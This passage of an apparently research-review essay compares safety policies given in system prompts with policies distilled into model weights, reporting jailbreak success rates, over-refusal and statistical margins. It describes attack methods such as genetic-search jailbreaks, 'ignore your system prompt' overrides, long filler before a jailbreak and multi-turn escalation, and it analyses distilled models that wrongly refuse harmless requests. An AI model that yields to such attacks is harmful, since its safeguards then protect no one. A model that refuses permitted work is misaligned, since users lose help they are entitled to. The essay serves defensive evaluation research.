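which means that w has to be below about 0.11. With equal weights, the prompt wins by 94.3% to 87.6%. Put another way, if a service received as many jailbreaks as harmless look-alikes, a harmful answer would have to be about eight times as bad as an unnecessary refusal for distillation to be worth it. With ten look-alikes per jailbreak, it would have to be eighty times as bad.

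Discriminability (d′) gives a comparison that doesn't depend on the weights. If every safe answer to a harmful request counts as a refusal, d′ is about 3.2 for the 14B model with the guideline in its prompt and 2.5 for the distilled one. If the distilled model were adjusted to answer 96.2% of the look-alikes, as the prompted one does, and its d′ stayed the same, it would handle only about 75% of the harmful requests safely.

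The over-refusal came partly from the amount of training. As Wang and colleagues increased the number of training examples, safety kept rising, but the share of harmless look-alikes answered fell sharply after 150 to 200 examples of each kind. In one case, the distilled 8B model refused a harmless request for a farewell scene between two fantasy characters, even though its reasoning included the points that the request stressed consent and that it should write the scene.

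The results for prompted policies also depended heavily on how well the policy was written. Qwen3-4B averaged 77.6% over the two measures with its own guideline and 92.8% with the 8B model's. The 4B model's guideline treated a clearly fictional setting as a reason to answer, an exception that many jailbreaks exploit. An operator who supplies a badly written policy could therefore lose most of the advantage in the table.

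Unlike most policies, SGASA's guideline was written for the kind of attack in the test. But a fixed prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies did nearly as well on the 14B model. With that prompt, the model handled 90.0% of harmful requests safely and answered 95.7% of the harmless requests that resembled them.

### The opposite ranking

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that a safety policy distilled into a model's weights resisted jailbreaks better than the same policy in the system prompt. The researchers adapted the policy from a risk-management document by NIST, the US standards agency. To train the distilled version of each model, they had GPT-5.4 write requests that would violate the policy and kept those on which the policy changed the model's behavior most. They then used on-policy distillation from a teacher with the policy in its prompt.

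The guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B judged the attacks. Fortress is a set of adversarial requests about national security and public safety. The XSTest columns give the share of harmless requests that the tested model answered in full.

| Model | WildJailbreak ASR, prompt | WildJailbreak ASR, distilled | Fortress ASR, prompt | Fortress ASR, distilled | XSTest answered, prompt | XSTest answered, distilled |
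|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 11.2% | 9.4% | 7.4% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3% | 12.4% | 43.2% | 15.4% | 85.2% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.6% | 4.8% | 16.6% | 7.2% | 82.4% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.1% | 8.5% | 24.2% | 13.6% | 71.2% | 87.6% |

The distilled policy did better in every pair, so no weighting of safety against over-refusal would reverse the result. It also beat the kind of prompted model it learned from. One likely reason is that the teacher improved during training. After each step, the researchers moved the teacher's weights 1% of the way toward the student's. After 50 steps, the original weights made up 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of the teacher, and the rest came from partly trained students. By then the teacher had the policy in its prompt and some of it in its weights. The researchers didn't report how well a distilled model does with the policy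 back in its prompt, so we can't tell from this experiment whether using both would work better still.

The distillation method probably explains part of the conflict with SGASA, which used SFT. Wu and colleagues also tried SFT, on safe answers from the model that had written the requests. The resulting models resisted jailbreaks almost as well as those trained with on-policy distillation, but they answered only 67% to 82% of the XSTest requests, about the same as with the policy in the prompt.

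Another part may come from the tests. PolicyAlign's over-refusal rates come only from XSTest, whose harmless requests are fairly easy to recognize. SGASA's distilled 8B model answered 95.6% of XSTest's harmless requests but only 83.3% of WildJailbreak's, which are written to resemble harmful ones. A model that does well on XSTest could still refuse a locksmith's question about keyless cars. PolicyAlign's models might therefore refuse more harmless requests than the table suggests.

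Even within on-policy distillation, the training objective alone can cause over-refusal. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to match a larger one that refused 17.5% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. When the objective compared whole answers, the student refused nearly all of these requests. Objectives that compared one token at a time didn't have this problem.

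Their explanation is that the whole-answer objective favors openings after which student and teacher already agree. If p₀(v) is the teacher's probability for opening v, and D(v) is the divergence between the student's and teacher's continuations after it, the student in effect learns from a distorted teacher with probabilities proportional to

p₀(v) × exp(−D(v))

Refusals are short and similar to one another, so D is small after a refusal. Suppose D is 0.5 after a refusal and 5 after a helpful opening. The weights are then 0.175 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.106 for refusing and 0.825 × e^(−5) ≈ 0.006 for helping, so the objective treats a teacher that refuses 17.5% of the time as one that refuses 95% of the time. A developer who saw only the result might conclude that distilled policies are overcautious, when the objective caused the extra refusals.

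### Adaptive attacks and the size of the sample

All of these jailbreaks came from fixed collections. Wang and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks on the models they had distilled. Both used a genetic search, which keeps and varies the most successful attempts. One attack varied readable framings for the request, and the other varied fragments added to its end. Each had about 12 tries at each of 100 harmful behaviors from HarmBench. The researchers tested both the SFT models and versions further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer.

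| Model and attack | ASR, undistilled | ASR, SFT | ASR, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, framings | 76.0% | 51.0% | 46.0% |
| 8B, added fragments | 84.0% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| 14B, framings | 54.0% | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| 14B, added fragments | 82.0% | 57.6% | 64.0% |

Distillation helped, but the attacks still succeeded on 28% to 65% of behaviors with very few tries. The table doesn't include results for the guideline in the prompt, so SGASA compares distilled and prompted guidelines only on fixed jailbreaks. Against an attacker who adapts, it shows only that a distilled guideline is better than none.

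With 100 behaviors, some of the differences in the table could easily be chance. If a model's true failure rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured on n requests is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At p = 0.51 and n = 100, this is 0.05, so a 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. For the difference between two independent rates, the two variances add up. The fall from 76% to 51% has a standard error of

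√( 0.76 × 0.24 / 100 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 100 ) ≈ 0.066

and 1.96 times this is about 13 points. The true fall is therefore probably between 12 and 38 points. The other three falls after SFT are 24 to 26 points with similar margins, so all four are very likely real.

The comparison of SFT with DPO is much less certain. Three of the four differences are 5 to 7 points, with margins of about 14, so they don't show which method is better. The exception is the framing attack on the 14B model, where SFT did better by 23 points, with a margin of 13. DPO improved on the undistilled model by only 3 points there, also well within the margin.

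These margins are calculated as if the two samples in each comparison were independent. Since every model was tested on the same behaviors, the true margins for these particular behaviors are probably somewhat smaller. But the calculated margins leave out variation between training runs, which can be large.

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier results. SGASA's percentages on WildJailbreak are consistent with a test set of about 210 requests of each kind. If that is the size, the distilled 14B model's 1.9-point lead in safety has a margin of error of nearly 5 points and might not exist. Its over-refusal rate is 15 points higher, with a margin of 6, so that difference is real. In the PolicyAlign table, the Llama model's gap on Fortress and Qwen2.5 7B's gap on XSTest, two of the smallest, are also within the margin of error, but the rest of that ranking holds up.

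### Suppressing a concept under attack

A different team, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, did attack both arrangements, though with simpler rules than a safety policy. They tested steering vectors, which change a model's activations as it runs. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the model continues with

h + αw + b

Training sets the direction w and the number b so that a positive α makes the model include a concept, such as a telephone number in every answer, and a negative α suppresses it. The training objective, called RePS, rewards answers containing the concept when the vector is added and ordinary answers when the model's activations in that direction are removed.

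The comparison used system prompts telling the model to avoid the concept. The suppression score is the harmonic mean of three scores from 0 to 2, for avoiding the concept, following the user's instruction and writing fluently, so an answer that scores zero on any of them gets zero overall. Without an attack, prompting scored higher, at 1.297 against 1.035 on Gemma 3 12B and 1.258 against 1.031 on Gemma 3 27B.

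The researchers then had users tell the model to ignore its system prompt, this time with 20 rules that a program could check:

| Defense | Score, 12 billion | Score, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Rule before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Rule after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Steering vector, ordinary training | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.870 | 0.734 |

On the smaller model, the better of the two prompts scored about a third as high under attack as prompting had scored without an attack. On the larger model, it scored about a fifth as high. The RePS vector kept about 84% of its score on the smaller model and 71% on the larger. These figures are rough because the tests with and without an attack used different concepts. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger model's weakness to its skill at following instructions, including the instruction to ignore the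 prompt.

The gap was smaller under many-shot jailbreaking with examples of broken rules. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the vector did much better than a rule placed before the user's message but only about as well as a rule placed after it. However, the model tended to leak the rule when it was placed last.

How far this result applies to safety policies depends on how similar enforcing a policy is to suppressing a concept. In both cases, an operator sets a rule, a user tries to override it, and a defense outside the context leaves the user no text to argue with. But a suppressed concept is unwanted in every answer, while the right answer under a safety policy can depend on who is asking and why. A vector that suppressed the whole subject of car theft would block help for a worried car owner as well as for a thief.

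The attack also targeted only one of the defenses. Telling a model to ignore its system prompt can do little against a vector that the operator adds during the computation. A fair comparison would have included a search for requests on which the vector fails. The researchers also describe prepending the system prompt to the user's instruction, which may have left the model without a separate system message to rank above the user's. Models with the instruction-hierarchy training that developers now use might have followed the rule much better.

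### Attacks over several turns

*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) comes closest to a real test of prompts against training. It compares two system prompts with adapters, which are small trained additions to the model, using attacks that adjusted to each defense. One prompt was a short instruction to refuse harmful requests and help fully with safe ones. The other was a 7,700-token abridgment of Claude's constitution.

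To make the adapters, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations that illustrate the constitution. They trained a LoRA adapter on these documents, which contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks. They trained a second adapter on similar documents about careful work, with no ethical content, and subtracted it from the first. The subtraction was meant to remove what the model had learned about the documents' style and keep what it had learned about values.

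The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B, calculated from the reported changes and averaged over three training runs for each adapter. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the attacks with StrongREJECT's rubric, counting only specific and convincing harmful answers. On XSTest, a partial refusal counts as half a refusal.

| Test | No defense | Short prompt | Constitution prompt | Constitution adapter | After subtraction |
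|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, four fixed jailbreaks | 35% | 13% | 12% | 3% | 4% |
| ASR, 75 random variations | 76% | 16% | 32% | 26% | 13% |
| ASR, attacker that rewrites its request | 44% | 26% | 19% | 19% | 3% |
| ASR, gradual escalation over several turns | 99% | 96% | 99% | 89% | 75% |
| ASR, several turns on related subjects | 95% | 90% | 92% | 77% | 59% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 5% | 10% | 13% | 22% | 24% |
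| Coding tasks solved | 46% | 44% | 45% | 21% | 25% |

Both prompts worked fairly well against single messages but were nearly useless against multi-turn attacks. The adapters did better against multi-turn attacks, though even the best one failed against most of them. The adapters also made the model refuse about twice as many harmless requests as the prompts did, and cut its coding score by about half. An operator would probably not accept these side effects in a general assistant.

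Over-refusal alone doesn't explain the adapters' advantage. In one of the three runs, the adapter after subtraction refused about 12% of the XSTest requests, about as many as the constitution prompt. The two multi-turn attacks succeeded against this adapter 78% and 67% of the time, compared with 99% and 92% for the prompt. This comparison is weak because the run was chosen after its results were known, but Lowet and Kurzeja also varied the adapter's strength and found that the adapter resisted multi-turn attacks better than either prompt.

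They suspected that the prompts failed because they were too far from the jailbreak, so they placed up to 65,536 tokens of the 1908 book *The Horse in History* between the system prompt and a fixed jailbreak. As the excerpt grew longer, the prompts protected the models less, until the models did worse than with no safety prompt. The adapters remained effective, since they act on every token.

A second possible reason is that a prompt is less able to correct an answer that has already become harmful. In *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026), a model without a safety prompt began answering a harmful request, and a copy with a refusal prompt took over partway through. The more the first model had written, the less often the second returned to a safe answer. An attacker who escalates slowly creates a similar situation, because the conversation contains the model's earlier compliance.

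However, the two arrangements didn't contain the same policy, since the adapter was trained on 45 million tokens based on the full constitution and the prompt was a summary. Rewording the prompt would probably not have closed the gap, because the researchers tried 20 versions of each prompt and found no large differences among them. The adapters' effects were somewhat smaller and more variable in three other model families. An adapter is also a separate part that the provider can remove or adjust, so its success is only indirect evidence about a policy distilled into all the weights.

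### The experiment that would decide it

None of these studies fine-tuned the protected models on a customer's task and attacked them again. Answering the whole question would take one experiment with four versions of the same model: with the policy in neither place, only in the prompt, only in the weights, and in both. Researchers would attack each version before and after fine-tuning it on something harmless, such as insurance letters. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

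| Where the policy is | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 70% |
| Prompt only | 20% | 30% |
| Weights only | 15% | 45% |
| Both | 8% | 14% |

In this example, the distilled policy works better than the prompted one before fine-tuning and worse afterward. The last row shows the results with the policy in both the weights and the prompt. Before fine-tuning, the prompt fails to stop 8 of every 15 attacks that get past the weights, or 53%. Afterward it fails to stop 14 of 45, or 31%, so the prompt helps more after fine-tuning has weakened the policy in the weights.

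A fair comparison requires the same policy in every version, including exceptions like the one in the car-theft rule. The starting model should have no safety policy in its weights, but it should be well trained to obey system prompts, because otherwise the test would underestimate how well the prompt works. Distillation should be done with equal care, using on-policy answers and an objective that compares tokens rather than whole answers. The fine-tuning data should leave out the policy text, as PTST recommends, and a separate run should include it.

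Each protected version should also refuse the same share of harmless requests before the attacks begin, for instance 5% of a difficult set like WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The researchers can match these rates by rewording the prompt or changing the mix of harmless and harmful training examples. Fine-tuning will shift the rates again, but the researchers should not readjust the model, because a customer wouldn't. They should report the new over-refusal rate and compare d′ as well as ASR.

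Each version needs its own attacker, which is told whether the policy is in the weights or the prompt and given the same number of attempts. Some attacks should run over long conversations, where the prompts did worst in Lowet and Kurzeja's tests. The final judge should be a model that wasn't used to filter or score the training data.

One hundred requests would be too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

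(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 900

requests for each version, or fewer if they analyze the answers to each request as matched sets. They also need several training runs. The three runs of the adapter after subtraction refused between 12% and 40% of XSTest's harmless requests, although they differed only in their random seed.

Running eight conditions three times each, with 900 requests per run and 50 attempts per request, would take about 1.1 million attempts. If each attempt uses 5,000 tokens across the attacker, the model and the judge, the attacks would cost about $5,400 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. Training the models would add to that, but a university group could afford the whole experiment with small open models.
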